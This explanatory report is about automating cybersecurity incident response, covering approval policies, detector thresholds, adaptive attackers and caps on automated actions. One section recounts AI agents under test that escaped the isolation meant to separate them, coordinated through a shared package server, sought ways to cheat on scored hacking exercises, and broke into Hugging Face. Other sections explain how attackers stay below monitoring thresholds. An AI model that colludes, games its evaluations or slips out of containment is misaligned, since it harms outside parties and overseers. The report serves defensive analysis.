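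The system checks a list of protected addresses twice, once when it processes the alert and again just before it acts, in case someone has added an address in the meantime. Every block has a time limit. A language model explains the alert and suggests what to investigate, but it cannot change the severity, the playbook or the time limit. The system records the administrator's approval separately from the result, because a firewall can fail to carry out an approved action.

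In tests, the rules chose the correct route in all 30 borderline cases, and the system handled 100 queued events without creating an unintended firewall rule. Processing took about 33 seconds per alert on average. If eight alerts arrived together and the system handled them one at a time, the last would not be finished for more than four minutes. However, a slow model does not delay containment for high-risk alerts, because the model writes its analysis afterwards. All the tests began with simulated alerts already in a database, so they show that the system follows its rules but not that the rules can recognise an attack.

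The most common actions differ in how much they disrupt besides the attack. Blocking an IP address takes one firewall command, but Huynh and colleagues point out that many people may share that address. An attacker can also often switch to another. Isolating a computer cuts all its connections except one to the security team, who can examine it remotely and release it later. Disabling an account prevents new logins, but open sessions may continue, so the playbook must also end them.

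In a traffic flood attack, thousands of machines send a website more traffic than it can handle, so genuine visitors cannot get through. The defender absorbs the flood by routing all the traffic through a much larger network, which filters out the attack traffic and passes on the rest.

### How fast attackers move

A denial-of-service flood can end before a person has time to approve a response. In June 2025, the internet company Cloudflare reported one that delivered 37.4 terabytes of data in 45 seconds, barely long enough for someone to open the alert.

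Intrusions take longer. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first access and first move to another computer. Its 2025 *Global Threat Report* gave an average of 48 minutes for criminal intrusions in the previous year and a fastest time of 51 seconds. The 2026 edition gave 29 minutes and 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells automated defences, and its figures cover only the intrusions it observed. Even if the true average were twice as long, a team that needed an hour to notice an alert and agree on a response would often be too late to confine the attack to one computer.

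The time budget depends on what the team is trying to prevent. An intruder may need half an hour to move to a second laptop, but much longer to gain control of the servers that run a business. In the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, the attackers took 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from initial access to full control of a production machine, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026).

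### The Hugging Face break-in

The attackers in July 2026 were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and agents given these looked for ways to cheat.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared server for software packages. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the exercises were scored. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the message board.

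The attack was harder to contain because the agents shared what they found. According to OpenAI, one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them for the others. The next day, another found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose its files, and agents in separate tests reproduced the trick. Shutting down either agent after that would still have left hundreds of others with its discovery.

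Defenders at both companies had chances to intervene:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the package server, which they had already taken over | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
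| 7–9 July | Reached the internet through a different weakness | OpenAI had restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | – | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, connected it to the break-in and contacted Hugging Face |

Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff saw the alert, traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using the package server as a message board. They decided that nobody needed to stop the test. Probing a network may not have seemed alarming in an exercise about hacking. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise how significant the messages were. Faster approval would not have helped, because the people who could have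 stopped the test misjudged what they saw.

Hugging Face had less warning. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts security signals with helping to detect the intrusion, which became clear only when the company considered several signals together. The attackers had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attackers took almost five hours to get from their first foothold to full control of a machine, so a responder who received a clear alert in the first few minutes could probably have approved containment in time.

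However, nobody could have approved a response to each action. Intelliway counts about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, in about 6,280 clusters. A reviewer who spent one minute on each cluster would have needed about 105 hours, almost as long as the attack.

Blocking one route at a time did not work well either. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the attacker rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a path. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked on 20 July for help revoking the credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already revoked them.

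The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, attributes the successful response to replacing credentials in bulk, replacing servers instead of repairing them, and using AI to reconstruct events. In a summary published by SANS, a security training organisation, one of the post-mortem's writers recommends rebuilding from known-good copies rather than trying to retrace an attack whose evidence may be partly fabricated. The Alliance's post-mortem also calls for AI agents to have named owners and for authority to shut them down to be granted in advance. Replacing every credential can interrupt many services at once, so an organisation needs to know before an attack who may order it.

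During the emergency, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. A containment drill should therefore use real attack records, or realistic copies, to test whether the supervisor's tools will accept them.

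### A faster policy that contained fewer attacks

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared human review with automatic containment in a simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The simulated company had 200 employees. Over a day and a half it faced 73 attacks, mixed with legitimate activity that looked suspicious, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. The detection software raised at least one alert for 39 of the attacks, so no response policy could contain more than 39.

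Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under the other, a language model judged the alerts first. If the model was at least 80 per cent confident that an alert was malicious, the software immediately isolated the person, device or service involved. The software closed alerts that the model judged harmless, and a person reviewed the rest.

| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
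|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | None | 16, of which 2 were wrongful |

The automatic policy was faster but contained about half as many attacks, because the model could dismiss alerts as well as act on them, and nobody looked at an alert again once the model had closed it. Canale tested two models as alert filters on the same attacks. One left 12 of the 39 detected attacks without any open alert, and the other left 17.

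The median times are therefore misleading on their own. The automatic policy's median of 8.9 minutes covers only the 17 attacks it contained, out of 39 detected. If uncontained attacks were included and counted as taking infinitely long, its median would be infinite, while the median for human review would still be finite because people contained 32.

One improvement would be to let the model contain attacks but not close alerts. People would then review everything it had not acted on, including the alerts it classified as harmless. This would keep much of the speed but lose much of the saving in labour. Canale did not test this arrangement but did test limits on closing alerts. In one version, the model could close an alert only if its confidence was at least 90 per cent and the detection software had not rated the risk very high. This recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that the weaker model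 had lost, but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

A more complete design used better detection and sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts. In three simulations, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached an analyst regardless of the model's verdict. The other 25 depended on that verdict, and Google's Gemini 4 missed none of them. In three further simulations, it missed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict.

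The simulation probably makes automatic containment look more accurate than it would be in practice. Two of the 16 actions a day were wrongful, or 12.5 per cent, but the simulated company faced about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of its size. If attacks were 100 times rarer and the amount of misleading legitimate activity stayed the same, the 14 correct actions a day would fall to 0.14, the two wrongful ones would remain, and about 93 per cent of actions would be wrongful. This is the same reason that most alarms are false when the events they detect are rare. Raising the confidence threshold would not solve the problem. When Canale raised it to 95 per cent, the software still took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful.

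Human review might also do worse in practice. An analyst who has to check 76 alerts a day will sometimes dismiss a real attack, much as the airline pilots approved instructions they should have stopped.

### Fatal delay or doubtful verdict

People who think waiting for approval makes a response too late can point to traffic floods, to the fastest intrusions, which are over before anyone can respond, and to attackers' freedom to work at night and at weekends. Hugging Face concluded from its own experience that defenders need AI to keep up with machine-speed attacks.

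Others accept the need for speed but doubt the automated verdicts. On this view, acting quickly on a wrong verdict only does the damage sooner. Canale concludes that a language model should not filter alerts autonomously, and Huynh and colleagues do not let their model select a response.

The 3CX breach of March 2023 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a security tool's verdict is correct. Attackers had inserted malicious code into 3CX's desktop phone application, which the company distributed to business customers as an ordinary update with a valid digital signature. On 22 March, SentinelOne's security software began flagging the application because of its behaviour. Customers asked on 3CX's forum whether this was a false alarm, and 3CX at first assumed it was. A week later, CrowdStrike publicly reported that attackers were using the application.

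The alarm was correct, and people who dismissed it left the attackers a week to work. Their doubt was still reasonable, because security software sometimes flags legitimate programs, this one came from a trusted supplier, and removing it automatically could have disrupted many businesses' phone service. The case supports the doubters' claim that a verdict alone is weak evidence, but it does not show that waiting is safe. A smaller action would have suited both sides. Security software could have blocked the application's connections to unfamiliar addresses for a few hours and shown an analyst which connections had prompted the alert. If the verdict had been wrong, most customers would have lost little.

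Official guidance also allows for both automatic and human responses. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), by the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and partner agencies, covers the software that collects security records and runs playbooks. It describes automation as a complement to human responders, and warns that the automation must act only on real incidents, without disrupting normal activity or getting in the responders' way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2024) lists both automatic containment by security software and containment that responders select by hand as examples of good practice. Both documents leave each organisation to decide which actions to automate and which to leave to responders.

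### Five actions

The table applies the earlier tests to a hypothetical medium-sized company. The numbers are starting points that the company would have to replace with its own measurements.

| Action | Time budget | Reversibility | Mode | Limits | What the supervisor watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter a traffic flood | Seconds | Immediate | Exception monitoring | Public website only; stops 30 minutes after the flood ends | Share of genuine visitors refused |
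| Block an outside address | A few minutes | One command | Exception monitoring | One hour per block; 50 new blocks an hour; no protected addresses | Number of blocks, and how many users share each address |
| Isolate an office laptop | Less than 30 minutes | A few minutes, plus lost work | Exception monitoring | Five laptops at a time; none used by on-call staff | Each isolation as it happens, and the trend |
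| Disable a staff account | About 20 minutes | A few minutes, plus interrupted work | Five-minute veto window | Three accounts an hour; no administrators | Pending actions, and where each account is active |
| Isolate a production server | A few hours | Slow, and customers lose service | Per-action approval | One server per approval | Services that depend on the server, and signs that the intruder has moved on |

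The numerical limits prevent a series of individually acceptable actions from adding up to an unacceptable one, as happened with MCAS. If the software tries to isolate a sixth laptop, either an attack is spreading or the detector is faulty, and a supervisor needs to find out which. An attack could keep spreading in the meantime, so someone has to be available to raise the limit quickly.

A block on an outside address can usually expire safely after a set time, because attackers change addresses and an innocent person may now be using the blocked one. An isolated laptop should not reconnect automatically, since the intruder may still control it. When its time limit runs out, the system should instead remind an analyst to examine the laptop.

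Requiring approval for each action on a server works only if someone can answer at any hour. If the first approver does not respond within 15 minutes, the request should go to a second. In the meantime, the software could take smaller steps that it already has permission for, such as blocking the server's connections to unfamiliar outside addresses.

Laptops and servers are in different groups because their costs of error and delay differ. Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop costs £500 in lost work, and waiting for approval creates a 5 per cent chance that an attack spreads and costs £50,000. The expected cost of delaying a correct isolation is then £2,500. For a server, suppose a wrongful isolation costs £200,000 and delaying a correct one costs £10,000 on average. Suppose also that an approver catches 70 per cent of errors in both cases.

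| Action | Share of proposals that are wrong | Saved by approval, per proposal | Cost of delay, per proposal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 12.5% | £44 | £2,188 | Act without approval |
| Isolate a laptop | 93% | £326 | £175 | Ask for approval |
| Isolate a server | 12.5% | £17,500 | £8,750 | Ask for approval |

The second row uses the error rate estimated for a company that faces far fewer attacks than Canale's. With that many false alarms, even automated responses on laptops would need human approval. Exception monitoring is therefore justified only if the detector is accurate on the company's own network, where real attacks are rare.

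### Extending the automation's authority

The safest way to measure accuracy is shadow running, in which the automatic controller receives live alerts and records what it would have done but takes no action. Analysts handle the same alerts as usual, and the company compares the two sets of decisions. The analysts should not see the controller's decisions before making their own, because automation bias could lead them to agree with its mistakes. The company should count missed attacks as well as wrongly proposed actions, since a controller that proposed nothing would miss every attack without making a wrong proposal.

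A long run without errors still leaves some uncertainty. If a controller takes *n* independent actions and none is wrongful, the highest error rate consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Independent trials | Wrongful actions | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

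A clean record over 300 trials therefore puts the rate below about 1 per cent. That may be good enough for isolating laptops. At 16 actions a day, as in Canale's simulation, a 1 per cent rate would mean one wrongful action about every six days. For an action that could stop the whole business, the same record would be much too little evidence.

The trials also have to be independent, and security alerts often are not. If a faulty software update makes 40 laptops behave strangely, the controller's 40 decisions are closer to one trial than 40. Suppose 300 correct decisions came from 12 incidents. If decisions within each incident were always right or wrong together, the company would have only 12 trials, and the upper limit would be 22 per cent.

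Shadow running cannot show the effects of real actions, such as whether isolating a laptop interrupts a backup or disconnects someone from an emergency call. The next step is a limited release in which the controller acts on one type of alert, for a small group of laptops, during hours when an analyst is available to reverse mistakes. The company can add more laptops first, then nights and weekends, and check the results after each expansion. It should keep a separate record for each kind of action, because success at isolating laptops is little evidence of success at disabling accounts.

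Permission to act without approval should also expire. It might last three months, and end sooner if the company changes the detector, the model behind the verdicts or the structure of its network, because the old trials were run on a different system. A named person with a budget should have to renew it after reviewing recent wrongful actions, missed attacks and the time people took to reverse mistakes. If nobody renews it, the controller returns to asking for approval, except for actions such as filtering floods, where waiting would defeat the purpose. For those actions, someone should get a reminder well before the permission expires.

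Even a recent record covers only the kinds of attack that occurred during the trial. Canale's most complete design detected 113 of 128 attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types. The 300-trial limit depends on future cases resembling past ones, and an adversary can deliberately choose attacks that differ.

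## Account for attackers who learn the thresholds

The error rates in the previous sections come from past cases, so using them to set policy assumes that future cases will be similar. Engineers can usually assume this because the disturbances they deal with do not react to the automatic controller. A corroding pipe leaks in the same way wherever the alarm is set. An adaptive adversary works out how the automation and its supervisors respond and changes behaviour accordingly, so the assumption fails in several places.

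| Premise | With faults and weather | With an adaptive adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Past error rates predict future ones | Next month's faults mostly resemble last month's | The opponent can repeat whichever attack the detector missed |
| Separate safeguards rarely fail together | Coincidences are rare unless the safeguards share a cause of failure | The opponent can aim at both |
| Rare weaknesses matter little | Chance seldom finds them | The opponent searches for them |
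| A known limit works as well as a secret one | A tank fills the same way wherever the limit is | The opponent can stay below it |
| No alarms means little harm | Serious faults tend to grow until they cross a limit | The opponent can hold the harm steady |

Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of the possible variations of an attack. If variations arrived at random, 1 per cent would get through. But an opponent who could privately test 100 independent variations would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that the detector misses, and could then use it every time. The miss rate in service would be close to 100 per cent, although the detector had not changed. The clean record over 300 trials is also a weak guide to performance against an opponent who can search for misses in this way.

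Weather and equipment also change. Parts wear out, and a detector tuned in summer may do badly in winter. But wear is as likely to produce a fault that the detector catches as one that it misses, whereas an opponent looks for changes that it will miss. *Human Adversaries*, a 2016 blog post by scriptjunkie on why security differs from engineering, contrasts security with bridge building, where gravity does not start pulling sideways once engineers have worked out how strong the cables must be. The post goes too far in listing the fight against polio among the fields where threats do not change, since microbes evolve resistance without planning anything. Unlike microbes, a human opponent can prepare for a defence before meeting it.

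Many detection methods for industrial plants began as ways to diagnose faults. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) argues that treating attacks as ordinary anomalies makes these methods less effective against an attacker who is trying to avoid detection. An adversary can also call for a different response. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic circuit-breakers when AI systems get out of control by accident, but a planned series of escalating measures when an AI system is working against the people trying to contain it.

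### How much harm can stay hidden

Trend monitoring still works against an opponent who knows exactly how it is set, though it does a more limited job. If the cumulative sum starts at zero, its value after *T* days is at least the total excess over the mean minus *kT*, where *k* is the daily allowance. It can be higher, because it never falls below zero, but not lower. If there has been no alarm, the sum is also no more than the alarm level, *h*. Therefore:

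total excess − *kT* ≤ *h*

total excess ≤ *h* + *kT*

With the earlier settings of *k* = 1.5 and *h* = 12, an attacker who avoids an alarm for 30 days can add at most 12 + 1.5 × 30 = 57 units. With a fixed limit of 20 a day and a mean of 10, the attacker could add 10 units every day, or 300 in total.

| Days without an alarm | Most excess under the cumulative sum | Most excess under the fixed limit |
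|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 30 | 57 | 300 |
| 365 | About 560 | 3,650 |

The fixed limit is tighter only for a single day. Over longer periods, *h* hardly matters, and the cumulative sum holds the attacker to about *k* units a day.

In practice, an attacker would probably achieve less than this, because the calculation assumes someone who can see or control all the ordinary activity and fill the remaining space exactly. An attacker who added 1.5 units a day to normal random counts without seeing them would set off the alarm after about three weeks on average, because some of the busy days would fall close together.

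Monitoring therefore limits undetected harm but does not eliminate it. Whether the limit is low enough depends on what is being measured. Fifty-seven extra failed logins in a month may do no damage, while 57 extra gigabytes leaving the network could include most of a customer database. Reducing *k* lowers the limit but causes more false alarms. At *k* = 0.5, the 30-day limit falls from 57 to 27, and false alarms increase from about one every six months to one every six weeks.

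### Scoring detectors by what they let through

Detectors are usually compared by how many of a set of test attacks each one catches, but this fails when the attacker knows the threshold and can stay below it. If the threshold is lowered, the attacker makes the attack smaller, so the detection rate is zero at every setting. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes measuring the largest deviation per minute that an undetected attacker could cause and the average time between false alarms. A detector is better if it allows less deviation for the same frequency of false alarms.

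Researchers tested attack detectors on a room-sized water treatment plant. Their cumulative-sum detector caught every attack they launched, including one on an acid pump that a simple threshold missed. They then assumed an attacker who knew the detector's model of the plant, its statistical test and its threshold, and who wanted to push the water below pH 5, where the acid damages filters and pipes. None of the detectors could prevent this indefinitely. The attacker would have needed more than five minutes against a detector with the most detailed model of the process, and less than three against one with a simpler model. The practical value of the better model is that it gives a supervisor more time to respond.

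In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow. A fixed threshold could prevent this only if it was so tight that it produced many false alarms. The cumulative sum prevented it with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. That interval is a rough estimate because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, long enough for only about three false alarms. It would also be far too short for a large plant, where one operator watching 100 such tanks would get a false alarm every 1.7 minutes. That is nearly six every ten minutes, about twice the level that requires action according to Emerson's figures.

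The cumulative sum also did better on recordings from a working American water utility and in a simulated power grid. Using pairs of closely related signals at the utility further reduced the possible deviation, provided the attacker controlled only one signal in a pair. But Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can feed the detector exactly the readings it predicts while doing anything to the plant, so the ceiling on deviation no longer holds.

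Fixed alarm limits alone do much worse. According to *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017), they offer little or no protection against an attacker who can falsify the measurement. The paper also notes that a detector produces some false alarms in normal operation, and that an attack can leave the alarm rate unchanged. A supervisor should therefore not take the usual number of alarms as evidence that all is well.

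Noise can also hide attacks. In one public dataset from a water distribution testbed, three of the 15 attacks were smaller than the normal random variation in the measurements. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) concludes that this limits how many attacks any detector trained without labelled examples can find.

Results from simulators can mislead even before the attacker adapts. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) added artificial attacks to data from the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant and from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. He set 11 detectors to produce at most about three false alarms a day. The table gives the share of disturbed measurements that the best detector of each type flagged.

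| Attack | Simulator, classical statistics | Simulator, neural networks | Real plant, classical statistics | Real plant, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with gaps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Loss of sensor precision | 100% | 79% | 100% | 0% |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 100% | 34% | 6% | 1% |
| Old readings replayed as live ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A buyer who saw only the simulator results would have badly misjudged the neural networks and every detector's ability to notice the flow oscillation. The two plants differ in many ways, so the drop may not be due to simulation itself. Blakely designed his attacks to stay within each plant's normal range, but not to defeat a particular detector. He says an attacker who could query the detector would be stronger, so even the real-plant figures may be optimistic.

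Random tests can also hide a weakness because they rarely produce the coordinated changes an attacker would choose. In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) studied a detector that compares 17 measurement channels on a hydraulic test rig. It flagged 82.8 per cent of random corruptions of a single channel. They also considered an attacker who controls between one and four channels and wants to change a particular prediction, such as whether the cooler needs repair. In 64.7 per cent of the combinations of channels and predictions they examined, some small coordinated change would shift the prediction with almost no effect on the detector.

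### Security response as a game

These measurements compare detectors but do not determine what to do when suspicion rises. That decision can be modeled as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a policy and the attacker, knowing the policy, chooses the best response for itself. The defender picks the policy for which that response does the least damage. A policy that holds up under this assumption does not depend on secrecy.

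The simplest policy is to contain a suspected attack when the expected loss from leaving it alone exceeds the cost of containment:

probability of an attack > cost of containment / expected loss if there is an attack

In an example from *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026), containment costs $15 million and the threshold is 21.9 per cent, which implies an expected loss of about $68 million. Tripling that cost raises the threshold to 65.7 per cent. If containment cost more than $68 million, the software would not act even if an attack were certain. An attacker who can estimate these costs therefore knows roughly how much suspicion the defender will tolerate, and can expect the most tolerance around the systems that are most expensive to interrupt.

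This formula covers a single moment and leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) includes that option. In its game, the attacker decides when to begin and end an intrusion, and the defender decides when to use each of a limited number of actions. The defender sees only security alerts and uses them to update the probability that an intrusion is under way, while the attacker sees everything the defender sees and does.

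Hammar proved that a threshold is the best answer to any given attacker strategy if more alerts are always stronger evidence of an intrusion. In symbols, the following ratio must never fall as the number of alerts *o* rises:

P(*o* alerts | intrusion) / P(*o* alerts | no intrusion)

The defender should then act once the probability of an intrusion passes a certain level. That level is the same or lower when more actions remain, so the defender can take the early, milder actions on weaker evidence and save the last for strong evidence. In Hammar's test, the first action was to revoke user certificates and the seventh was to cut off all incoming traffic.

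The condition is reasonable for noisy attacks, but it could fail against an intruder who makes a network unusually quiet. A low count might then be more suspicious than a moderate one, so no single threshold would work.

Hammar tested the policy on a virtual copy of a 31-component network, after measuring its alerts over 23,000 periods of 30 seconds. He compared the policy with two alternatives, acting on any alert and following a rule based on Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program. Both alternatives did worse as the simulated attacker adapted to them, while the computed policy improved. It blocked more of the attacker's traffic than either alternative, though the Snort rule interrupted slightly fewer legitimate users.

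This is good evidence that a fixed rule loses value once an attacker can respond to it. But Hammar's attacker could adapt only its timing. Its actions within each intrusion came at random from a fixed list, so it could not learn to produce fewer alerts. The policy's model of an intrusion still assumes that disturbances do not react.

Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, ran a similar experiment on an emulated industrial network with two water tanks. The defender could see only how much traffic passed between parts of the network, and could reset a computer, a tank's control process or everything. One attacker went straight for the tanks, another explored first, and a third avoided components that the defender had recently reset. The best learned policy used the traffic to estimate how far the attack had progressed. It performed almost as well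 as a policy with full information about the attacker's actions, and in simulation it beat a threshold rule that used the same kind of estimate. It performed worse on the emulated network than in the simulation used to train it.

Le and Stadler trained and tested the policy against the same three attackers, and even the adaptive one followed a fixed rule for adapting. They have not yet added safety constraints, so the policy could order a reset when the physical process cannot tolerate one. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) proposes testing recovery commands on a virtual copy of the system first. For now, computed policies are more useful for testing how an existing rule would fare against an attacker than for replacing the people who approve disruptive actions.

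### What the countermeasures cost

**Independent measurements** give the attacker more to falsify. Chebolu and colleagues also examined a model that predicts crop yields from five sources of data. An attacker who controlled any of 6 of the 31 possible combinations of sources could change the prediction unnoticed. A direct check on fertiliser use reduced the six combinations to two, and adding a check on the area planted eliminated those. These results are for a simplified linear detector, but they show why it helps to choose a measurement that covers a known gap.

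Each new measurement needs equipment, calibration and maintenance, and will cause some false alarms. It also has to reach the supervisor by a separate route, because a second sensor on a network the attacker already controls adds little. Running different kinds of detector on the existing data is cheaper. One of Blakely's detectors looks at how fast measurements change, so it missed a constant shift that others caught easily, but it caught four other attacks perfectly.

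**Randomised checks** make it harder for attackers to plan around a known rule. In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021) propose that the defender choose the alarm threshold at random for each period. The attacker may know the possible thresholds and how often the defender uses each, but not which one is in use.

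Suppose a low threshold costs £30,000 a period in false alarms and limits undetected harm to £20,000, while a high one costs £5,000 in false alarms but allows £100,000 of harm. Always using the low threshold costs £50,000 in total, and always using the high one costs £105,000. If the defender instead uses the low threshold in 80 per cent of periods, a large attack succeeds only in the other 20 per cent. The attacker then gains an average of £20,000 from large attacks, the same as from small attacks that always succeed. False alarms cost an average of £25,000, so the total falls to £45,000.

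The saving is modest, and it depends on Umsonst and colleagues' assumption that a detected attack gains nothing. An attacker who does most of the damage before anyone responds would be less deterred. Changing thresholds also takes work, and on a large plant each change could introduce a mistake. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) gives some support for the general idea. In every case it reports, the defender did at least as well by committing to a randomised monitoring plan as at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side commits first and neither could gain by changing its plan alone.

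Reviewing a random sample of actions is simpler. If the 57 units that can escape the cumulative sum in a month are 57 separate actions, and a person reviews 5 per cent of all actions, the chance of examining at least one harmful action is:

1 − 0.95^57 ≈ 95%

If the reviewer recognises only half of the harmful actions examined, the chance of catching at least one is still 76 per cent. With about 357 actions in the month, this takes about 18 reviews. The selection has to be random, since an attacker could avoid a schedule. Sampling does little against harm concentrated in one action, which would escape review 95 per cent of the time. Such an action needs prior approval or a limit that prevents it.

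**Protected baselines** stop an attacker from gradually changing what counts as normal. The ceiling of *h* + *kT* holds only if the mean stays fixed. If a regularly recalculated mean rises by 0.1 a day, the 30-day ceiling rises from 57 to more than 100. The organisation can prevent this by storing the baseline where the monitored system cannot alter it and requiring a named person to approve changes. However, this causes more false alarms when the business changes for ordinary reasons. If normal activity really grew from 10 to 11.5 a day, the alarm would sound about every three weeks until someone approved a new baseline. The person approving it also has to check why activity rose, because otherwise they could approve an increase the attacker caused.

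The most direct way to test the assumption that disturbances do not react is to use a **red team**, a group of people whom an organisation asks to attack its own systems. The organisation should tell them the thresholds, then record whether anyone noticed the attack and how much harm the team could have done before anyone stopped them. Skilled testers are expensive, and tests on live systems can interrupt the work they are meant to protect. The findings go out of date when the detector, the network or the attackers' methods change.

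Red teams can find more weaknesses by choosing their tests carefully. Chebolu and colleagues ranked possible attacks by how much harm each would cause relative to the evidence it would give the detector. Ten checks in that order typically found four real weaknesses, compared with none for ten checks in random order. A simpler ranking, by how strongly each set of channels affected the prediction, also found four, so an organisation could start with that. A red team finding nothing is weaker evidence of safety from attackers than a clean run of random trials is of safety from random faults, because the next attacker may have more time or a better idea.

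## Prepare for attackers who trigger the response or mislead the supervisor

An attacker who knows the thresholds can stay below them to avoid a response or cross them on purpose to trigger one. If false evidence makes the software isolate computers or lock accounts, the response itself causes the damage. Attackers can also flood the supervisor with alarms or falsify the information the supervisor sees.

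### When the response does the damage

In October 2024, someone sent connection requests across the internet with false return addresses, making them seem to come from servers in Tor, a network that lets people browse anonymously. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a Tor Project blog post, describes how this led to automated complaints to the companies hosting the servers, and how some of those companies blocked or suspended the servers. Volunteers and security researchers found the source and shut it down on 7 November. A few servers had gone offline temporarily, but Tor's users were unaffected.

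The harm was small, but the attacker did not have to break into anything to cause it. A sender can forge the return address on a connection request, so the address does not prove where the request came from. The hosting companies could have checked their own traffic records to confirm that the accused servers had not sent the requests.

Attackers sometimes trigger a damaging automated response by accident. In 2017, IBM X-Force investigated QakBot, a program that steals banking logins. As QakBot guessed passwords to spread through company networks, it triggered rules that lock an account after repeated failures, and hundreds to thousands of employees lost access. According to Threatpost, the lockouts were a side effect. Internet censorship systems have a similar weakness. In *Your Censor is My Censor*, Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) found that an outsider could trick such a system into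 blocking the connection between two other parties.

Requiring more confidence before the software acts does little to stop attackers from triggering it. Suppose it isolates a computer at 95 per cent confidence, because 95 of every 100 past cases with similar evidence were real attacks. If an attacker forges that evidence for 1,000 healthy computers, each will still score 95 per cent, because the score is based on past cases in which nobody was forging the evidence. The software will then wrongly isolate all 1,000.

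Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, suggest requiring two independent signs of ransomware before isolating a computer. This helps only if the attacker cannot forge both. The paper also describes a hypothetical company where maintenance puts the clocks out of step, so time-based login codes start to fail. The security software mistakes the failures for an attack and cancels credentials across the whole company. The gaps identified include the lack of a signal that maintenance was under way and of a cap on how much the software could affect. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports a real but smaller accident in April 2025, when false alerts about leaked passwords locked people out of Microsoft accounts at various organisations.

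A cap works whether the evidence is true, mistaken or forged:

worst-case harm from wrongful actions ≤ number of actions allowed × greatest harm per action

### A cap of 50 isolations an hour

Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, of which 200 are critical servers. Without approval, the software may isolate at most 50 computers an hour and no critical servers. The table shows the worst an attacker could do with forged evidence, using the earlier costs of £500 for wrongly isolating an office computer and £200,000 for a server.

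| Limits | Most computers isolated | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | £44.9 million |
| Critical servers excluded | 9,800 | £4.9 million |
| Servers excluded and cap in force; someone stops the software within an hour | 50 | £25,000 |
| Servers excluded and cap in force; nobody notices for eight hours | 400 | £200,000 |

The first figure is probably too high, since customers can lose a service only once, however many servers go down. The second is probably too low, because the staff who would repair the damage need computers too. For the same reason, the company should also protect the computers its security team uses, since an attacker who can choose any 50 would start with those. The cap should apply to any 60-minute period, not to each clock hour. Otherwise, an attacker could trigger 50 isolations at 1:59 and 50 more at 2:00.

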